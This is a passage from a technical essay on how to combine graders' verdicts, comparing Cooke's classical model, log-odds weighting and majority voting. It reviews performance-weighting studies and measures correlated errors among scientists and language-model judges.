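Whether this is a fault depends on what the graders know. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, imagines two experts forecasting tomorrow's toss of a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each has seen one toss land heads, so each gives heads a probability of 2/3. The right combined forecast is 2/3 if they saw the same toss and 3/4 if they saw different tosses, but any average of their forecasts is 2/3.

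The usual alternative to the linear pool is the logarithmic pool, which averages the experts' log-odds instead of their probabilities and so gives confident experts more influence. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), one expert gives an event a probability of 0.1% and another gives it 50%. With equal weights, the linear pool is about 25% and the logarithmic pool about 3%. If the first expert is well calibrated and the second knows nothing, both results are too high. The classical model does better here because an expert who says 50% has an information score of zero and gets no weight, so the pool is 0.1%, the same as from Bayes' rule.

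Information scores thus solve the problem of graders who know nothing, but not that of many graders who each know a little. To combine what those graders know, the analyst has to add their log-odds instead of averaging them. As Neyman explains, this is exactly right if the experts' evidence is independent given the outcome and the analyst adds only each expert's change from a shared starting point. Suppose 80% of answers are correct, and two graders who can't judge an answer both give it 0.8. Adding their full log-odds would give 0.94, although neither has learned anything about the answer.

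*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) cites a proof by Ranjan and Gneiting that any weighted average of differing, well-calibrated probability forecasts is badly calibrated, unless one forecast gets all the weight. So even if every grader were well calibrated, a weighted average of their differing probabilities would fail the classical model's calibration test, given enough seed questions.

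Real experts are seldom ideal, though, and when they are overconfident, averaging their probabilities is safer than adding their log-odds. Suppose three graders each say 0.9 but are right only 60% of the time. If all three say "correct", the true probability is 0.77. Averaging gives 0.9, but adding log-odds gives 0.999. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) credits Hora with showing that a linear pool can be better calibrated than its overconfident members. Before adding log-odds, an analyst must check on seed questions that the graders' probabilities are well calibrated.

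### The information score is not the log-odds weight

The other reason for the strong grader's dominance is how fast the classical weight grows with accuracy. In a linear pool, a grader moves the result away from one half by her weight times the distance of her stated probability from one half. For a perfectly calibrated grader with accuracy p, her pull on the pool is therefore proportional to

information score × (p − 0.5)

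This is what the analyst should compare with the log-odds weight. The table gives both relative to a grader who is right 60% of the time:

| Accuracy | Log-odds weight | Information score | Pull on the classical pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 70% | 2.1 | 4.1 | 8.2 |
| 80% | 3.4 | 9.6 | 29 |
| 90% | 5.4 | 18 | 73 |

When a grader's accuracy is not far above one half, the log-odds weight their vote should get is roughly proportional to their margin over guessing. The information score grows with the square of that margin, and the vote's pull in the classical pool grows with the cube. Doubling the margin therefore about doubles the weight the vote should get but multiplies its pull by about eight.

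Majority can therefore beat the classical model even when every grader is perfectly calibrated. Suppose one grader is right 80% of the time and four are right 70% of the time. Any three of the weaker graders have more combined log-odds weight than the best grader and the fourth weaker one, so majority is the best possible rule, and it is right 86.3% of the time. In the classical pool, the best grader is outvoted only if all four others oppose her, and the panel is right 84.2% of the time.

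Luck in the calibration scores adds to the problem. Suppose three graders are each right 70% of the time and perfectly calibrated. With many seeds and no cut-off, one grader's calibration score will exceed the other two combined about half the time. That grader then decides every answer, and the panel is right 70% of the time instead of the 78.4% it would get by majority.

### When the rules agree

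If every grader does better than chance, all three rules give the same verdict when the panel is unanimous. They also agree when each dissenter can be paired with a different majority grader who is at least as accurate, as long as the classical weights reflect accuracy and not luck.

The rules agree on every possible split only if the graders are fairly similar. With four graders who are right 70% of the time, log-odds weights always give the majority's verdict unless the fifth grader's accuracy exceeds about 84%. The classical model starts to depart from the majority when the fifth grader's accuracy is about 75%. Between about 75% and 84%, these departures make the panel less accurate.

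Panels of language models show the same tendency. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, weighting beat majority on MMLU-Pro by 1.0 percentage point for three similar models and by 3.6 points for seven models of mixed quality. But those weights came from a logarithmic score on the seed questions, not from Cooke's product of calibration and information.

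### What the classical model adds and what it costs

Majority agreement produces a verdict and a vote count, while the classical model produces a probability, which the analyst can use to choose which answers to recheck. Stated probabilities also let one grader's opinions vary in strength. Suppose a well-calibrated grader is 99% sure of half her verdicts and 61% sure of the others. She is right 80% of the time, so a weighted vote would give each of her verdicts a log-odds weight of 1.39. The weight should be 4.60 for the verdicts she is 99% sure of and 0.45 for the others.

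Cooke's model also leaves a record of why each grader has a given weight. Anyone who doubts a result can look up the graders' calibration and information scores, recompute the weights and see how the verdict would change without a particular grader. Majority voting weights all graders equally, so nobody has to justify the weights, but it never reveals which graders are close to guessing.

Cooke's model gives graders a long-run incentive to report honestly. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* notes, however, that critics have objected that the calibration score is not itself a proper scoring rule. Log-odds weights based on seeds also reward honest verdicts, because a grader's best guess gives her the best chance of being right. Dawid and Skene's method gives a weaker incentive, because a grader who finds an error that she expects everyone else to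 miss may look more accurate if she doesn't report it.

The main drawback is that a few graders can decide everything. In the panel of five, the strong grader determines every verdict under both weighted rules, so the panel makes all her mistakes. This is acceptable if she is right 90% of the time, but ten seeds can't establish that she is. A grader who is right only 60% of the time has a 4.6% chance of getting at least nine of ten seeds right, and there is a 17% chance that at least one of four such graders will. If that grader also claims to be 90% sure of every verdict, the classical model can't distinguish him from the strong one. Majority voting limits his influence to one vote. When one grader overrules four, an analyst can at least read the reasons they recorded before rejecting the answer.

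## What studies of performance weighting have found

Weighting panel members by their performance on seed questions can improve the panel's combined answer only if members differ in performance, the differences persist from one question to the next, and a few seed questions can reveal them. Researchers have tested this on dozens of panels, most of which gave quantiles for unknown quantities. Cooke took part in several of the main tests.

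### Scores on the same seeds

The simplest test is to score the performance-weighted pool and the equally weighted pool on the same seed questions that set the weights. Cooke did this for 58 panels from 2006 to 2021, using item weights. He reports that performance weighting had the higher combined score (calibration times information) in 53 panels, the higher calibration score in 45 and the higher information score in 56. Counting from the figures in his table instead gives 54, 46 and 57.

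*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 expert panels. On average, the combined score was 3.4 times the equal-weighting score with optimized global weights and 3.9 times with item weights, but only 1.8 times when the best expert received all the weight. These averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few extreme panels.

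Testing performance weighting on the same seed questions used to set the weights favours it, because the analyst has chosen the cut-off that gives the best score on those questions. Suppose five experts are all perfectly calibrated and answer many seed questions. Their calibration scores are then random numbers between 0 and 1. An analyst who gives all the weight to the expert with the highest score will report 0.83 on average, but can expect 0.5 on new questions.

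Counting wins also doesn't show how well the winning method performed. In a five-expert panel from Spain, performance weighting won although both pools had calibration scores below 0.0001. In a four-expert panel from Nebraska, it lost badly because it gave all the weight to the best expert, whose calibration score was 0.03, while the equally weighted pool scored 0.37. Averaging had apparently widened the ranges of experts who were individually overconfident.

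### Scores on held-out seeds

A better test scores the pools on questions that were not used to set the weights. The target questions would be ideal, but their true values are seldom known in time, so researchers hold back some of the seed questions. For a panel with ten seed questions, Colson and Cooke set global weights from eight and scored the performance-weighted and equally weighted pools on the other two. They repeated this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight, then divided the performance-weighted pool's average combined score by the equally weighted pool's.

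The ratio was above 1 in 26 of the 33 panels. If the two rules were equally good, the chance of getting at least that many would be about 1 in 1,000. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 panels and found a ratio above 1 in 42 of them. The chance of that, under the same assumption, would be about 2 in 10 million.

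The weights' advantage is therefore very unlikely to have come only from fitting them to the seeds, though some of it did. In the 33 panels, the average ratio of the weighted pool's score to the equally weighted pool's fell from 3.4 on the original seeds to 1.4 on held-out ones. The held-out ratios ranged from 0.44 to 7.5. The lowest came from the San Diego panel, even though its weighted pool had outscored equal weighting by 0.61 to 0.36 on the original seeds.

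Performance weighting did better than equal weighting on held-out seed questions because its distributions were more informative, even though it scored lower on calibration. In the 49 panels, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi consider this loss modest and more than offset by the narrower distributions. They point out that a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5.

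But a test on two held-out seed questions can barely detect ranges that are too narrow. Suppose an analyst takes a perfectly calibrated pool with an information score of 0.5, the average for equal weighting in the 33 panels, and halves its ranges. If errors follow a normal distribution, the new 90% ranges contain the true value only 59% of the time. On two seed questions, the average calibration score falls from 0.56 to 0.32, but the information score rises from 0.5 to about 1.09. The combined score therefore rises from 0.28 to 0.35, even though the pool is now overconfident. Some of the 42 wins could have arisen this way.

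An earlier test by Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, is more reassuring on this point, because with eight held-out seeds, halving the ranges would lower the combined score. Cooke took 13 panels with at least 16 seeds each, set the weights from one half of the seeds and scored the pools on the other half, then swapped the halves. Performance weighting won 20 of the 26 comparisons. Its calibration score was higher than equal weighting's in 13, the same in six and lower in seven. If the two rules were equally good, the chance of at least 20 wins would be about 0.005. Cooke gives 0.0012, which is the chance of more than 20. Both figures treat the comparisons as independent, but the two for each panel involve the same experts, so they are not fully independent.

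Held-out tests also show that the weights can be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 seed questions. When Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi set the weights using different sets of 13 of those questions, eight experts received some weight at least once. For seven of them, the weight ranged from 0 to 100%. The researchers conclude that such tests support the method but can't validate the particular weights a study uses.

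The best predictor of success was having at least one very good expert. The average ratio was 2.1 when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, and 1.2 otherwise. The numbers of experts and seeds mattered less. The model will therefore probably help little when all the graders on a panel are mediocre.

### The random expert test

Held-out tests must divide a small number of seeds, and their results depend on how the analyst builds the pool. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi avoided both problems by asking whether the differences between experts could be due to chance. For example, an expert may have been tired, or the seeds may have happened to suit her. If chance explains all the differences, the experts on a panel are interchangeable, and shuffling their answers among them should make no difference.

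To shuffle a panel, a computer takes each seed question and randomly reassigns the real experts' answers, one per invented expert. An invented expert therefore has a mixture of real experts' answers, but the panel as a whole still contains the same answers.

Suppose a panel has two experts and ten seeds. The first expert's 90% ranges contain all ten true values, five on each side of her medians, and the second expert's contain none. Their calibration scores are 0.55 and nearly zero, which average about 0.28. After shuffling, each invented expert misses about five values and scores about 0.01. The shuffled panels contain nobody as good as the first expert, so their average score is far lower than the original panel's. If both real experts had missed five values at random, shuffling would have changed little.

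The researchers shuffled each of the 49 panels 1,000 times. If experts were interchangeable, the real panel's average calibration score should be in the top 5% of its shuffled versions for two or three panels, but it was for 20. It was above the shuffled median in 42 panels, compared with about 24 or 25 expected by chance. The results were similar for the best and worst scores in each panel and for the spread of scores.

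Luck therefore can't generally explain the differences between experts, though it might in some panels. The researchers estimated that experts were interchangeable in about a fifth of panels. The lowest scores were harder to reproduce by shuffling than the highest, so there is stronger evidence that some experts are consistently poor than that some are consistently excellent. For a panel of graders, this would favour using seeds to exclude the worst rather than to rank the rest.

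Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi go further, arguing that equal weighting could match performance weighting only if experts were interchangeable, so evidence that experts differ is also evidence that equal weighting can't match it. This doesn't follow. If one grader is right 80% of the time and four others are right 70% of the time, the graders differ, but majority vote is still the best rule if they err independently. Experts may also differ in ways that ten seed questions are too few to measure. The test shows that experts differ in ways that weights could exploit, but only a comparison of the pools can show whether the classical model does so.

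### What the critics say

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the weights encourage experts to be honest about each quantity and how the method performs on seeds that didn't set the weights. To answer the second question, he removed one seed at a time, recomputed the weights from the rest and used them to predict the missing seed. Performance weighting won in nine of 14 panels, which could easily be chance.

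Cooke checked half of Clemen's numbers and found them correct, but he thinks Clemen's method is biased. Removing a seed raises the weight of experts who did badly on it, and the pool is then tested on that same seed. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin that has landed heads five times and tails five times. One expert had given heads a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2. Weighted by the probability they gave to the results, the two experts tie, and the pool gives heads 0.5. Without one of the tails, the first expert gets four times the other's weight, and the pool gives tails only 0.32. Likewise, without one of the heads, the pool gives heads only 0.32. Over all ten tosses, the pool's likelihood is (0.32/0.5)¹⁰, or about 1%, of what it was with all the data.

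The example is weaker evidence against Clemen's test than it seems, because it fixes the result at exactly five heads in ten tosses. Averaged over all possible results of ten fair tosses, the logarithmic score from leaving one toss out equals the score that weights from nine tosses would earn on a new toss. The low score reflects a real loss in performance, since nine tosses never split evenly and the weights always follow the noise. Clemen's test may still have been unfair, because calibration scores don't add up over questions as logarithmic scores do, but the coin example doesn't show how unfair it was.

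Other researchers got mixed results with the same design. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weighting in an analysis of 28 panels, but no significant difference in a later analysis of 40. Colson and Cooke object that many of Lin and Cheng's scores differ widely from those of Excalibur, the standard software. In the interview *Building on Foundations* (2021), Cooke says studies with such discrepancies can be set aside. Excluding them is fair if the code was wrong, but it leaves his own group's program as the main source of evidence. He and Colson adapted that program from one by Eggstaff and colleagues and corrected it until it matched Excalibur exactly.

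Another objection is that most of these tests judge the classical model by its own score, calibration times information. The method is designed to maximize that score, so a high result is weak evidence for a reader who doesn't accept the score as a measure of quality. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi therefore also measured how close each pool's median was to the true value. The plain average of the experts' medians had errors typically 1.65 times as large as those of the performance-weighted pool and 1.46 times as large as those of the equally weighted pool.

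Dividing one figure by the other shows that the equally weighted pool's errors were only about 1.13 times as large as the weighted pool's. Most of the improvement therefore came from pooling whole distributions, which doesn't require seed questions. In one panel, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The experts' medians averaged 533, while the medians of both pools were close to 200.

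These comparisons used the same seeds that set the weights. On held-out seeds, Eggstaff and colleagues found the weighted pool's median closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million predictions. Those predictions are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they reuse the seeds of 62 panels in different combinations. Cooke cites an earlier Delft study that found no significant difference between the two pools' medians, and replies that the model is meant to describe uncertainty, not to produce accurate medians. However, a panel that has to accept or reject answers needs correct decisions more than an accurate description of its uncertainty.

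Held-out tests cannot show whether the weights work on the target questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi concede that their results might not extend to those questions if experts differ because of something specific to the seed questions. The random expert test doesn't resolve this because it also uses only seed questions, so someone consistently good at recalling recent statistics would pass it easily.

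The argument continued in 2015 in the journal *Risk Analysis*. Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, questioned whether weighting experts unequally is worthwhile. Cooke (2015), replying under the same title, objected that their evaluation had not used the extensive public data on experts' performance. Bolger and Rowe answered in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015), asserting in the subtitle that only experimental evidence can settle the matter. The public data are too extensive to ignore, but they come from studies in which nobody could score the weighting rules on the target questions.

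### Likelihood weights and citation weights

Even if unequal weights help, Cooke's formula may not be the best way to set them. An alternative is to weight experts by the probability they gave to what happened. For quantities, this means multiplying the densities that an expert gave to the true seed values. Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang, in *On the Performance of Social Network and Likelihood Based Expert Weighting Schemes*, compared these likelihood weights with global weights from the classical model and with equal weights. They used the five panels in their database whose experts had given five quantiles instead of three.

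The table gives each pool's combined score:

| Panel | Likelihood weights | Classical model | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options traders, share index | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Options traders, risk analysts | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Groundwater transport | 0.30 | 2.11 | 0.17 |
| Dike failure | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Fine particles and health | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.35 |

(The paper has 0.1842 for likelihood weights in the share-index panel, but its calibration and information scores for that pool multiply to 0.018.)

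The classical model had the highest score in all five panels, and likelihood weights beat equal weights in three. This test again used the classical model's own measure and the same seed questions that set the weights. Surprisingly, likelihood weights produced the pool with the highest likelihood in only two of the five panels.

They also reward experts for overstating their certainty, because an expert's expected density is highest if she puts all her probability on the value she thinks most likely, however unsure she is. Cooke's method avoids this by giving no weight to an expert whose calibration falls below the cut-off.

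The same researchers tried citations as an easy substitute for seed questions. In seven panels on nuclear accidents, they weighted each expert by how many of the other panel members' papers cited that expert. The resulting pools usually scored higher than equal weighting but always lower than performance weighting. Citations were sometimes badly misleading. In the panel on early health effects, the calibration score was 0.002 with citation weights, 0.09 with equal weights and 0.39 with performance weights. This result is a reason for caution about giving eminent graders extra votes.

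### Yes-or-no events

The evidence so far comes from experts who estimated quantities, while a grader judges how likely an answer is to be correct. The best-known success of performance weighting on yes-or-no events is Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The project selected a small group of "superforecasters" from more than 3,000 volunteers, based on their record of forecasting current events. Colson and Cooke see this as support for performance weighting because it amounts to giving 98% of the participants no weight.

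The project's result is only indirect support for the classical model, because the project measured performance with the Brier score, which Cooke rejects for weighting experts. In *Building on Foundations*, he adds that the approach takes too much time and too many people to use for scientific questions. It discards 98% of participants, which is impossible in a field with only a dozen qualified graders.

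Judging whether published findings will replicate is closer to grading. In the Melbourne-based repliCATS project, groups of researchers read a published claim and estimate the probability that a repeat of the study would succeed. Like graders, they judge scientific work they didn't produce, and the result is eventually a yes or a no. When researchers lack seed questions for such a task, they can weight people by substitutes for past performance, such as the quality of their reasoning or their willingness to change their minds. These weights don't test Cooke's model, because they don't use a calibration score.

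### Panels of language models

The study closest to AI evaluation, Zheng and Zhang's *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, published in July 2026, used language models in place of human experts. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which has four options per question, and the harder MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten. Each model gave a probability for every option. The researchers used 20% of the questions in each subject as seeds and the rest as targets, and averaged their results over five random splits.

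They call their method "Cooke weighting", but it differs from the classical model. A model's weight in a subject is proportional to

exp(average of ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave to the correct option of a seed question. This is the geometric mean of those probabilities. A model that gave the correct options 0.9 and 0.4 on two seeds would have a geometric mean of √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. The formula has no p-value, no information score and no cut-off. The study is therefore not a test of the classical model proper.

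The weights are closer to the likelihood weights that Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang tested, but they favor better models much less strongly. If one model's geometric mean is 0.8 and another's is 0.4, the first gets twice the second's weight, regardless of the number of seeds. Likelihood weights would give it twice the weight after one seed and about a million times the weight after 20.

This mild weighting keeps any one model from dominating the panel. On MMLU-Pro, the overall log scores of the three strongest models imply weights of roughly 41%, 35% and 24%, so any two would outweigh the third, although the actual weights varied by subject. In the classical model, by contrast, one expert often has all the weight.

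Zheng and Zhang compared their weights with several baselines. Majority counted each model's most probable option as one vote, and equal averaging pooled the probabilities with equal weights. Global weighting used the same log score but gave each model a single weight for all subjects, while accuracy weighting used the share of seeds a model got right in each subject. The strong panel consisted of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.4. The mixed panel added four models of varying ability. The table has the percentage of target questions that each rule got right:

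| Rule | Three strong, MMLU | Three strong, MMLU-Pro | Seven mixed, MMLU | Seven mixed, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 94.19 | 86.99 | 92.27 | 84.22 |
| Equal averaging | 93.86 | 86.02 | 92.10 | 83.81 |
| Accuracy weighting | 94.14 | 86.45 | 92.72 | 85.30 |
| Global weighting | 94.17 | 86.86 | 93.27 | 86.99 |
| Log-score weights by subject | 94.04 | 88.03 | 94.27 | 87.78 |
| Best single model | 93.75 | 87.77 | 93.50 | 87.97 |

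With three strong models on MMLU, majority voting did as well as any weighting. Its lead of 0.15 points over the log-score weights was smaller than the variation between random splits. The log-score weights beat majority voting in the other three tests, most clearly with the seven mixed models on MMLU-Pro.

Most of that lead arose because adding the weaker models lowered majority's result by 2.8 points but lowered the log-score weights' result by only 0.25. The weighted panel of seven still did slightly worse than its best member alone. An analyst could have identified that model from the same seed questions and used it without the other six.

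Weighting also reduced confident mistakes, defined as wrong answers with a probability above 70%. In the mixed panel on MMLU-Pro, these made up 4.97% of answers under majority voting, 1.82% with log-score weights and 1.76% with equal averaging. The reduction evidently came from averaging probabilities instead of counting votes, since equal averaging reduced these mistakes at least as much as weighting did.

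The weights helped most when the researchers added five artificial experts to the three strong models. These artificial experts were generally reliable but confidently wrong about economics. On economics questions, log-score weights by subject were right 88.89% of the time, global weighting 84.74%, majority voting 71.56% and equal averaging 67.41%.

Majority voting would have done even worse on yes-or-no verdicts, because models that are wrong must all choose the same answer. Five wrong models would always outvote the three strong models. On a question with ten options, the five may choose different wrong answers, so three correct votes can still win.

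Giving an expert a different weight for each subject helps only if every subject has enough seeds. In the mixed panel on MMLU-Pro, log-score weights for each subject did 0.7 points worse than global weighting with five seeds per subject and 0.6 points better with 50. A panel of scientists with 15 seeds in total would do better to give each grader one weight.

Several features of the experiment made it easier to weight the models than it would be to weight scientists. The seed and target questions came from the same benchmarks, every question had an answer key, and the models could answer hundreds of seed questions without getting tired. Zheng and Zhang also leave open-ended answers, the kind scientists usually grade, to future work.

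Nobody appears to have published a direct test on scientists grading AI answers. Such a test would be easier to run than one on nuclear accidents, because some AI answers have checkable results. Graders could state the probability that each answer is correct, and the analyst could set the weights from some answers and score both rules on the others.

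## How often graders make the same mistakes

Majority agreement, log-odds weights and Dawid and Skene's method all rely on graders making their mistakes independently. No published study seems to have measured whether this holds for scientists grading AI answers. The nearest evidence comes from scientists checking answers about their own papers, from the Delft expert panels, and from panels of language models.

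### Agreement and correlated errors

Graders who know their field often agree simply because they are often right. Suppose that half of the answers are correct and that two graders are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors. They give the same verdict on 82% of answers, and their verdicts have a correlation of 0.64. This correlation is harmless because it comes only from both graders' verdicts following the truth.

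Errors are correlated when some dependence remains after the analyst takes the true answer into account. Suppose that each of two graders wrongly passes 10% of incorrect answers. If they err independently, they will both pass about 1% of them. If they both pass 5%, they share mistakes. For two graders with the same error rate r, the correlation between their errors is

ρ = (share of answers that both get wrong − r²) / (r(1 − r))

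In this example, the correlation between the two graders' errors is (0.05 − 0.01)/0.09 = 0.44. The correlation is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are always wrong on the same answers.

The analyst should calculate ρ separately for correct and incorrect answers. If two graders each fail 5% of correct answers and pass 40% of incorrect ones, their errors have a correlation of 0.18 over an equal mix of the two, even if those errors are independent within each group. This correlation arises only because incorrect answers are harder to judge, and Dawid and Skene's method already allows for that.

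Agreement rates alone can't show whether graders' errors are correlated. If two graders are each right with probability r and their errors have correlation ρ, they disagree on a share 2r(1 − r)(1 − ρ) of answers. If they disagree on 18%, each may be right 90% of the time with independent errors, or 80% of the time with an error correlation of 0.44. The analyst needs to know which answers are correct to tell these cases apart.

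### Why scientists might err together

Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, model an expert's estimate as a weighted average of several pieces of evidence, plus random error. Suppose two experts see the same two uncorrelated pieces of evidence. One gives them weights of 2/3 and 1/3, and the other does the reverse. Without random error, the experts' estimates have a correlation of 0.8. If the two pieces of evidence have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the estimates rises to 0.93. Experts can therefore disagree about which evidence matters most and still reach similar estimates, because they see the same evidence.

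This correlation is between estimates, not errors, so part of it may only mean that both experts are tracking the truth. But when the shared evidence is misleading, it misleads both of them. Graders share more than evidence, and several things could lead them to the same wrong verdict:

- They have similar training. Computer architects who never learned to look for timing leaks in `&&` will all pass the side-channel answer.
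- They read the same literature. If a published result is wrong and nobody has corrected it, most specialists will accept an AI answer that repeats it.
- The wrong answer is plausible. An AI system told one scientist that a diffractive optic works through processes such as reflection, refraction and absorption. These are real optical processes, but the principle behind such a device is diffraction.
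- They follow the same rubric. If it covers only what an answer says, they may all ignore what it leaves out.
- They skip the same details, such as page numbers and references, because checking them is tedious and they usually turn out to be right.

### Fabricated citations

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the diffractive optic example and also provides the best evidence of skipped details. The researchers recruited ten scientists and engineers through NASA's Langley Research Center, each with at least ten years of research experience. Each chose three papers they had written and asked twelve questions about them. A system built on a small open model, Mixtral 8x7B, answered from the text of the papers. The scientists first read the answers and pointed out any faults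 they noticed, then reviewed the answers again with a checklist of 34 questions.

Without the checklist, only one of the ten scientists noticed that the system had fabricated citation details, apparently because it had got that scientist's name wrong. With the checklist, the count rose by eight. The paper describes these counts as numbers of experts, which would mean that nine of the ten eventually found such errors, but its text names only five who found them with the checklist. Either way, at least half of the scientists had at first overlooked fabricated details in answers about their own work.

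All ten scientists noticed without help that the system had misinterpreted a paper, so they were not careless in general. They also knew enough to check the references, since few people know a paper's references better than its author. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the scientists didn't know language models often invent citations, and that checking references took too long for a two-hour session.

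This is good evidence of a shared blind spot, but it doesn't provide the correlation, ρ. That depends on how often two graders are wrong about the same answer, and no two scientists judged the same answer because each judged answers about their own papers. The study also counted how many experts found a type of error, which doesn't show what share of such errors each expert missed.

A blind spot like this would produce correlated errors among panel members who graded the same answers. Suppose that in 30% of incorrect answers the only fault is a fabricated citation, which each grader misses 90% of the time, and that each grader misses the faults in the other 70% only 20% of the time. Even if graders err independently within each group, any two graders' errors over all incorrect answers have a correlation of 0.43. A majority of five would pass 99% of the answers with a fabricated citation,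 usually by 5–0 or 4–1.

### The Delft panels

When experts on a panel answer the same seed questions, their errors can be tested for independence. In *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, Kallen and Cooke (2002) did this for 28 panels from Delft. For each seed question, they recorded whether each expert's median was above or below the true value. They then compared how often each pattern of highs and lows occurred with how often independent errors would produce it, and used simulations to judge whether chance could explain the difference.

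They rejected independence at the 5% level in about half of the panels (12 of the 26 with p-values in their table), and remarked that many people would have expected more dependence. But as they noticed, the result depended heavily on the number of seeds. The test rejected independence in 11 of the 12 panels with at least 15 seeds, and in only one of the 14 with fewer. The simplest explanation is that the test can't detect the dependence with so few seeds, not that those experts erred independently. In the study of Dutch office rents, for example, the average correlation was 0.32, yet the p-value was 0.69.

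The dependence between experts could be strong. On a panel about how material from a nuclear accident disperses, eight experts answered 23 seed questions, and the average correlation between the experts was 0.55. On ten of the questions, all eight experts' medians were on the same side of the true value. If the experts had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one question on average, given how often each expert was too high or too low.

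Wilson later analysed all the studies in the Delft database (*An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, 2017) and found correlations between different experts' answers more often than between one expert's own answers. The experts in these studies estimated quantities, and a median that is too low is not the same as a wrong verdict. Still, the studies show that specialists who answer the same questions often err in the same direction.

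### The effective number of graders

To see how much evidence a panel loses, suppose that k graders each have an error rate of r and that every pair has the same error correlation ρ. The share of graders who are wrong about an answer then has variance

r(1 − r)/k × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

For n independent graders, the variance would be r(1 − r)/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of graders:

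n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a group of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. The formula is the paper's result for equally correlated experts, and it also applies to seeds that share a source paper.

As k grows, n approaches 1/ρ, so adding graders soon stops helping:

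| Graders | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 25 | 7.4 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| No limit | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |

With a correlation of ρ = 0.4, a panel of 25 graders is equivalent to fewer than three independent graders. The eight experts on the nuclear panel had an average correlation of 0.55, which made them equivalent to about 1.6 independent experts.

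Real pairs of graders are not equally correlated, so the average correlation that analysts usually put into the formula can mislead. Suppose five of nine graders studied under the same professor and always make the same mistakes, while the other four err independently of them and of one another. Ten of the 36 pairs have a correlation of 1 and the rest have 0, so the average is 0.28 and the effective number of graders is 2.8. That is too high under majority agreement, because the five always form a majority and the panel is exactly as good as one of them. It is too low for an analyst who knows about the group, who could count it as one grader and have five independent opinions.

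### What panels of language models show

Language models can judge thousands of items, so researchers can measure their correlations much more precisely. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked them whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the most common answer among 100 human annotators.

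The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the effective number was

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. They all gave the same answer on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if they had erred independently. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single model at 71.8%. With nine independent models that had the same error rates, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time.

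Part of this correlation may come from the answer key. On 22 of the 51 items that every model got wrong, fewer than half of the annotators had chosen the answer in the key, so it is debatable whether the models were wrong. But ambiguity doesn't explain all of it. On the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67. On a different task, with a key that didn't depend on annotators, it was 1.99.

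In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found a lower correlation among ten judges, made up of five small open models with two prompts each. The judges chose the better of two responses, and their errors on 1,133 pairs had an average correlation of 0.206. The ten were therefore equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

More accurate models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each graded 91% to 93% of 400 pairs correctly, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.41 independent graders. Using models from different developers didn't help much in either study. The highest correlation in Kohli's panel was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

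A higher effective number does not guarantee better verdicts. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker ones into a panel with an effective number of 3.83, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. In another experiment, they altered the answer key so that a group of judges with a shared bias would all be wrong on up to 20% of items. The majority became less reliable, but the correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent.

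Correlated errors also affect the conclusions researchers draw from a panel's verdicts. An analyst might treat ten judges' votes on 100 items as 1,000 independent observations. When Hossain and colleagues treated votes this way, up to 28% of their comparisons showed a significant difference between two systems that disappeared once they counted each item as one observation.

### What carries over to scientists

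The same arithmetic applies to any panel, so if scientists' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, nine scientists would also be equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. However, we can't infer much about how correlated scientists' errors are from the correlations measured for models. Models learn from much of the same text, and every model on Kohli's panel received the same short prompt. Scientists have different teachers, have run different experiments, and can look things up. But the dozen specialists in a narrow field may have trained in the same few laboratories and may referee one another's papers.

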